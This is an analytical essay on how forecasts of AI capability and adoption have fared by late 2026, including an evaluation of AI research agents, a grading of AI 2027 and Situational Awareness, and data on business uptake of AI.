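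Growth could also be explosive for a while even if weak links remain. If people still had to do 5% of the work, and nothing could make them faster at it, output could rise at most twentyfold. An economy growing at 30% a year would take more than eleven years to reach that ceiling. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the necessary work people will still have to do and how soon machines will take over the rest.

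Patel gives one reason to expect the gains to come suddenly. In office work, a few excellent people produce much of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally good. AI that matches an average employee may therefore add less than people expect, and AI that matches the best could add far more.

### Can AI do research without a researcher?

If AI isn't yet good enough to remove these barriers, it might do the research that makes it good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this idea in August. Most earlier tests gave agents a score to improve, such as the speed of a training program, but real research also involves choosing what to try and recognising when an attempt has failed.

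Submitting AI-written papers to conferences is one way to test this, but reviewers are inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports the failures. Three of its four attempts at automated research failed, and the fourth produced a paper for a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

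Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan, ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and web access, but it couldn't look up the papers' answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work.

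The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors' own, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also had other AI systems review their drafts. These systems found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They ignored length limits and finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent.

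A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, which suggests that the result wasn't due to a quirk of one model. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. There was also no human comparison. Few researchers could write a paper for a leading conference in six days, but this objection is weaker because the agents didn't run out of time.

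Some of the failures look easy to fix. A company could train a model to use its whole budget or keep to a page limit. Poor judgement about which ideas deserve more work is a more serious problem, and the team disagreed about its cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had settled on an approach too early and couldn't make use of criticism.

METR's findings at Anthropic in November seem to point the other way, since it concluded that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress. But METR was told that this came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, according to its report as quoted by Zvi. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, ETV Bharat reports. Both results can therefore be right, because an agent that would fail as an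 independent scientist can still save a good scientist weeks of work.

This weakens the conclusions a reader might draw from the August study. Research can speed up considerably before AI can do it alone, so the agents' failures aren't evidence against an acceleration, though they do suggest that people were still supplying the judgement. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and the models Kirgis and colleagues tested are no longer the best.

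Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make rapid progress on anything a computer can check, such as a model's efficiency. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they don't expect this to produce an explosion in AI progress as a whole. Evidence from mathematics counts against part of their case. Narayanan said in July that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, but by November AI had helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. AI can evidently do original work where it can check its answers. The August study tested the harder case, in which nobody can write a program that recognises a good result.

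Computing power also limits how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. A researcher at METR (2026) guessed in July that people would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If the same relationship held, a tenfold increase in productivity would make progress about 3.6 times as fast. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the following year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some bottlenecks may not be visible yet. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centres until companies started building enormous ones.

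### Why faster research needn't mean faster adoption

Suppose an AI that could run a hospital's billing department is four years away, and hospitals would then take ten years to adopt it. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total from 14 years to 12, and even instant research would cut it only to ten.

Faster research could slow adoption at first, because buyers would have more reason to wait and evidence about a model would go out of date sooner. A hospital may finish a two-year trial of a system only to find that the supplier has withdrawn it.

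Research would speed up adoption if it solved the problems that hold buyers back. An AI that reliably flagged its own mistakes would need less checking, and one that learned from a few corrections would need less preparation. Cheap, capable robots would extend AI to physical work. These improvements would matter more to a hospital than higher scores on mathematics tests.

Adoption could also make AI more capable. Patel imagines millions of agents learning from their jobs and returning what they learn to a shared model. Each customer would then improve the product for the next, unlike with the electric motor. But if AI has to learn from work, slow adoption would also slow its improvement. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand agents working as consultants would learn much more than the next thousand. Companies may also refuse to let an agent carry their methods to a competitor.

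### Observations that would separate the two views

Most evidence so far fits both views. Slow productivity growth could mean that AI faces lasting barriers or that it isn't yet good enough to remove them. The following observations would better distinguish between the two views.

| What to watch | Result expected if better AI removes the barriers | Result expected if the barriers are mostly external |
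|---|---|---|
| Time between AI passing realistic tests of a task and firms routinely using it | Shrinks with each generation of models, even in medicine and banking | Shrinks only where firms need nobody's permission |
| A firm that switches to a better model and changes nothing else | Output soon rises sharply | Output rises only after the firm changes its procedures |
| New firms built around AI | Take a large share of many markets, including regulated ones | Succeed mainly in software, marketing and similar fields |
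| Human work needed to install AI for one more customer | Falls with each generation of models | Stays about the same as models improve |
| Places with the same models but different rules | Differences in use disappear | Differences in use persist |

The second row is the most direct test of Patel's claim. Firms switch models at different times, so economists could compare those that have switched with similar ones that haven't. If a better model raised output in firms that had reorganised but not in the others, lack of capability couldn't be the whole explanation.

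Anyone who studies only the tasks for which firms have already adopted AI will find short lags for recent models, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing each task as soon as AI passes the tests for it and counting every task on the list, whether or not firms adopt AI for it. If the time for half the tasks on a list to reach routine use fell from 36 months to 24 and then 12 on successive lists, techno-realists would have to explain why.

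Market share is a better measure of new firms than the number of start-ups or the money they raise. Investors can subsidize low prices for years, so an AI-based insurer would be strong evidence if it kept its customers while charging enough to cover its claims.

Economic growth is a poor early test because it is noisy and, according to Epoch AI, measured real GDP growth could fall even during full automation.

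Rules can also change because AI improves. If software found cancers far more reliably than doctors did, voters and hospitals might press regulators to let it work alone. If regulators agreed, better AI would have removed an external barrier. To test this, researchers should record how long regulators take to change a rule once good evidence is available, and whether that delay gets shorter as AI's advantage grows.

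## How well have the forecasts of each side held up?

Those comparisons will take years, but the deadlines for many older forecasts have already passed. The best-known failures, such as Hinton's on radiologists and Musk's on robotaxis, came from people who expected fast change. Techno-realists have made fewer testable forecasts, and some of those were also wrong.

### How to keep score

A forecast is worth scoring only if it names an outcome anyone could check and a date that has passed. Forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of how much people use it need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. The same rules must apply to claims that AI will do something and claims that it won't.

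Leaving out the date helps people who predict that AI will succeed. A prediction that AI will cure cancer could come true, but without a date it can't be proven wrong, because whoever made it can always ask for more time. A prediction that AI will never beat good human forecasters could be proven wrong any day, and no amount of waiting will prove it right. Techno-realists therefore take a real risk when they say "never", while forecasters who say "soon" without giving a date deserve no credit for it.

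Even careful forecasts for the next twelve months often fail. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The rate doesn't measure skill by itself, because anyone can raise it by predicting obvious things, but it suggests that a few misses shouldn't discredit a forecaster.

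### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. At the time, even a determined user could get a language model to add single-digit numbers correctly only somewhat more than half the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* still says the post reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Two of its errors were predicting events too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022.

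He was less accurate about how people would use the technology. He expected AI-generated propaganda to increase, but it didn't. Many others made the same mistake, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists election manipulation among the dangers that many people thought were imminent but that hadn't materialised by 2025.

Alexander wasn't a neutral judge, since he wrote his assessment while launching a new forecast with Kokotajlo, but Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. Selection bias is a better reason for caution. Many people write about the future of AI, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because his post turned out well. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of getting the main developments right by luck, about ten would do so. The forecast he made after becoming known is a fairer test.

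### Grading *AI 2027*

That later forecast is *AI 2027*. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in the story. These are some of the items it checked:

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
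| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Month in which the leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The pace score compares how fast events happened in reality with how fast they happen in the *AI 2027* scenario. In the scenario, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI's value took until October to rise by the same amount, so the group scored the pace of this item at 44%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, and the two items averaged 80%.

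The group then averaged across categories, such as computing power or money, and got between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging all 15 predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged only about 58%. The lower range is the better summary because companies buy computing power, and the dispute is about what they get for it.

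Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. A strict marker would use the graph, because that is what readers saw. The item that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said this was because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The speed-up was growing about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair correction, though a lower start still delays the date at which the speed-up reaches any given level.

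In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The group calculated that at 65% of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace it had predicted, using about 75% as its working figure. The rise from its earlier estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the group had dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been unusually slow. Its largest error was now on public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey it chose as a measure. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects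 under state direction, which happens in its scenario by mid-2026.

Since METR's November report, the evidence has put the story ahead of the world on what AI can do in tests and possibly behind it on how much AI speeds up research, a difference that a single percentage hides. On research, if METR is right about Anthropic, the item that scored 17% in February is now five months ahead of the story. On tests, a central run of the group's 2025 model had AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's best figure for a public model was 27 hours with 50% success, less than a quarter of that length. Closing the gap would take at least seven months at the recent rate of doubling. The size of the gap is approximate, because unreleased models may be better and METR had changed its tasks.

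A good score for 2025 and 2026 also lends little support to the forecast for 2027. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden break after that. The first could be accurate in every detail without the second happening. Replying to a similar point, co-author Lifland said that evidence separating the two views should appear before the break, but that people would have to look for it carefully.

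### Aschenbrenner after two and a half years

*Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. Several of its claims had dates, or described trends that should be visible by now.

| Aschenbrenner's claim | Evidence | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | They do on most tests of knowledge and reasoning | Right about capability |
| Computing power for training leading models grows about threefold a year | The largest training run may not have grown between February 2025 and February 2026 | Doubtful |
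| AI investment reaches about $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Big technology firms expected to spend $5 trillion by 2030 | On track |
| One big company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $60 billion that spring | Late |
| Models that anyone can download fall far behind | The best Chinese models were about seven months behind in August 2026 | Wrong |
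| Artificial general intelligence by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | The date hasn't passed | None yet |

The second row relies on the AI Futures Project's guess that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5. The group stressed how uncertain this was, since companies keep such figures secret. If the guess is right, capabilities kept rising through 2025 for reasons other than larger training runs, so Aschenbrenner could be right about how capable AI will become but wrong about how it gets there.

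The forecast in the fifth row was clearly wrong, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their secrets so that the country would keep a lasting lead. The very best models are still private, as he could point out, but a lead of several months is much less than he hoped for. He was wrong about how AI would spread, though his forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up well.

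### Two dated forecasts from Anthropic

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is unusually easy to check for a company forecast. Redwood Research proposed counting it as wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do the remote part of scientific research for most individual companies
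- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The Redwood post, written in late 2025, gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by the date Anthropic had forecast, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that will be mild evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because the odds shift towards Redwood's estimate by a factor of 0.94/0.5, or slightly less than two. If it does arrive, that will be much stronger evidence against Redwood's judgement, because the odds shift towards Anthropic's estimate by a factor of 0.5/0.06, or more than eight.

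The forecast looks unlikely to come true. By the post's calculation, steady progress towards it would have required AI, by September 2026, to succeed at most engineering tasks that take a person many months. At OpenAI in October, agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. But the post's own forecast from past trends was too low for performance on tests. It put the time horizon at 16 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had measured 27 hours by November.

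Amodei also forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said that this had come true at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and that people had read too much into the forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), still calls it clearly wrong, and he is right if "code" means the world's code. Models may well have been able to write most of it by then, but Amodei wrongly expected programmers elsewhere to change their habits as fast as his own staff did.

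### What techno-realists said AI wouldn't do

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

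The prediction that AI would not out-persuade trained humans by a meaningful margin now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction was only about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". Donors give up money, but they may be glad to have supported the charity. A stricter test would offer people $10 and have AI systems and human experts try to talk them into taking $5 instead, with nothing in return. Until someone runs a test like that, the exact prediction hasn't been disproved, but the reasoning behind it looks weak. Narayanan and Kapoor expected human limits to leave AI much room to pull ahead in only a few real tasks, and persuasion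 was one of only two examples they chose of tasks where AI couldn't do so.

They have done better at predicting the consequences. AI that can out-argue a champion debater hasn't visibly swung elections, and the wave of propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted didn't arrive on time either. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and a machine has to get their attention before it can persuade them.

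Their prediction about forecasting is harder to score, because forecasting contests are noisy. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose the difference between an AI's score and a human team's varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an average advantage of d to stand out from chance by two standard errors, a contest needs about this many questions:

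n = (2 × 0.2 / d)²

Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes 400 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,600. Several questions about the same election provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions, since one surprise can decide them all. An AI that wins a contest of 50 questions may have won by luck.

The rules of the contest matter as much as its length. The human team should have only simple tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor's wording suggests, not the AI it competes against. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how large an advantage counts as "meaningful".

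### Creativity and the proofs of autumn 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan qualified his July 2026 remark that AI seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a large collection of puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of his explanations was that people, unlike current AI, improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it and can come back from a night's sleep with a better one. He called his explanations hypotheses that still needed testing.

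Three results in mathematics tested these forecasts within months. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse". In November Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar.

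None of these is a narrow puzzle. Narayanan was describing AI as it stood in July, not predicting December, so his statement isn't a failed forecast. But "nowhere close" would have been a poor guide for planning the next six months in mathematics.

The proofs also expose a gap in his argument. Narayanan calls creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task", and expects AI to improve mainly where a computer can check the answer. But a computer can check a proof that needed a creative idea, even if it can't check whether the idea is creative, and training can reward whatever led to the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is a little like going back to a problem for a second look, which Narayanan thought AI couldn't do, although much of the cut may have been routine tidying. His distinction between what a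 computer can and can't check still holds for subjects such as history or product design.

### Did business use of AI stall?

Sceptics have also misjudged how much people would use AI. In an article that Mint republished in January 2026, *The Economist* called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy" and described the adoption of AI by business as stagnating. It had several pieces of evidence:

- Weighted by employment, the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by about a point to 11%, by its own estimate from Census Bureau data.
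- A survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues showed use at work falling from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September.
- The share of working-age adults using generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.
- The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI had levelled off at around 40%.

Business use then rose from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026 by the Census measure, which kept the same question wording throughout, and Ramp's figure reached 56% by September. The article had said that AI companies needed about $650 billion a year in revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, up from about $50 billion. That requires growth of about 67% a year for five years. By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already taking in about $60 billion a year.

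*The Economist* did note that household use of computers also slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s. But it gave too much weight to a dip that lasted a few months. Hartley's survey showed a nine-point fall in one summer, which should have raised doubts about the survey because no other source showed so large a fall. The figure for daily use has held up better. It was still 12% in November 2025, when far more people had tried AI at work, so the sceptics had a point about depth of use.

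### Firms predicting their own behaviour

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed (2026), compares their answers with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. Use later rose faster than firms expected. By the end of 2025 their expectations were close to the outcome. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

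The early error was small in absolute terms. The forecast growth of a quarter would have raised the share of firms using AI from about 3.7% to 4.6%, while the actual growth of 14% raised it to 4.2%. The later match is more impressive, but it applies only to the total. If one firm plans to use AI and doesn't, while another uses it without having planned to, the errors cancel out. Firms in finance and professional services, where AI is especially useful, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

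Firms have been much worse at predicting what AI would do for them. The economists compared early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to offer new goods or services. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, the contribution of labour to output didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Plans to replace staff were evidently a poor guide to whether an industry would need fewer workers, though these are industry averages from before generative AI and can't show how any one firm fared.

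### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributes the change to months of debate with people who disagreed, AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

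Patel's view of today's AI has changed much less. One reader who used AI every day at work had seen nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether he had a real job where he used it daily too. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeated his view that current models learn too poorly on the job, and said it was naive to think GPT-6 could already do all office work. He now expects research to remove that weakness soon, which is a forecast about capability.

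His revision doesn't show which of his forecasts is right, and nobody can score the new one for some time. Either that forecast or his slower one of December 2025 is probably far off. Other forecasters revised theirs in the same month, but not independently of him. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project called METR's report the single biggest influence on its revision. If METR's estimate is too high, all of these forecasts will be wrong.

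### Errors about capability and errors about use

People who expect fast change have been most wrong about how AI would be used. Hinton, Amodei and, in 2021, Kokotajlo all had a good sense of what AI would soon be able to do, but misjudged what doctors, programmers or propagandists would do with it. Techno-realists have been most wrong about AI's capabilities, in persuasion and in mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect, since each side has studied the part it misjudged less closely.

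Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks back at a survey in which people interested in AI forecast the year ahead. The respondents were too optimistic about capability as measured by SWE-bench Verified, where they expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 and the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

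One explanation is that "use" covers two things. A few heavy users, especially programmers, can multiply their spending within a year without anyone else having to change, and how much they spend has surprised forecasters on every side. Replacing a profession or reorganising an industry requires many people to change together, and forecasts of that have nearly always been too early.

The techno-realists' record on practical use also looks better than it might because they have made so few numerical predictions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published 15 quantitative predictions for a single year and then publicly graded them, including the misses. Narayanan and Kapoor's closest equivalent is their remark that 2027 would look much like 2025, which will probably be true for most office workers in January but is already false for research mathematicians.
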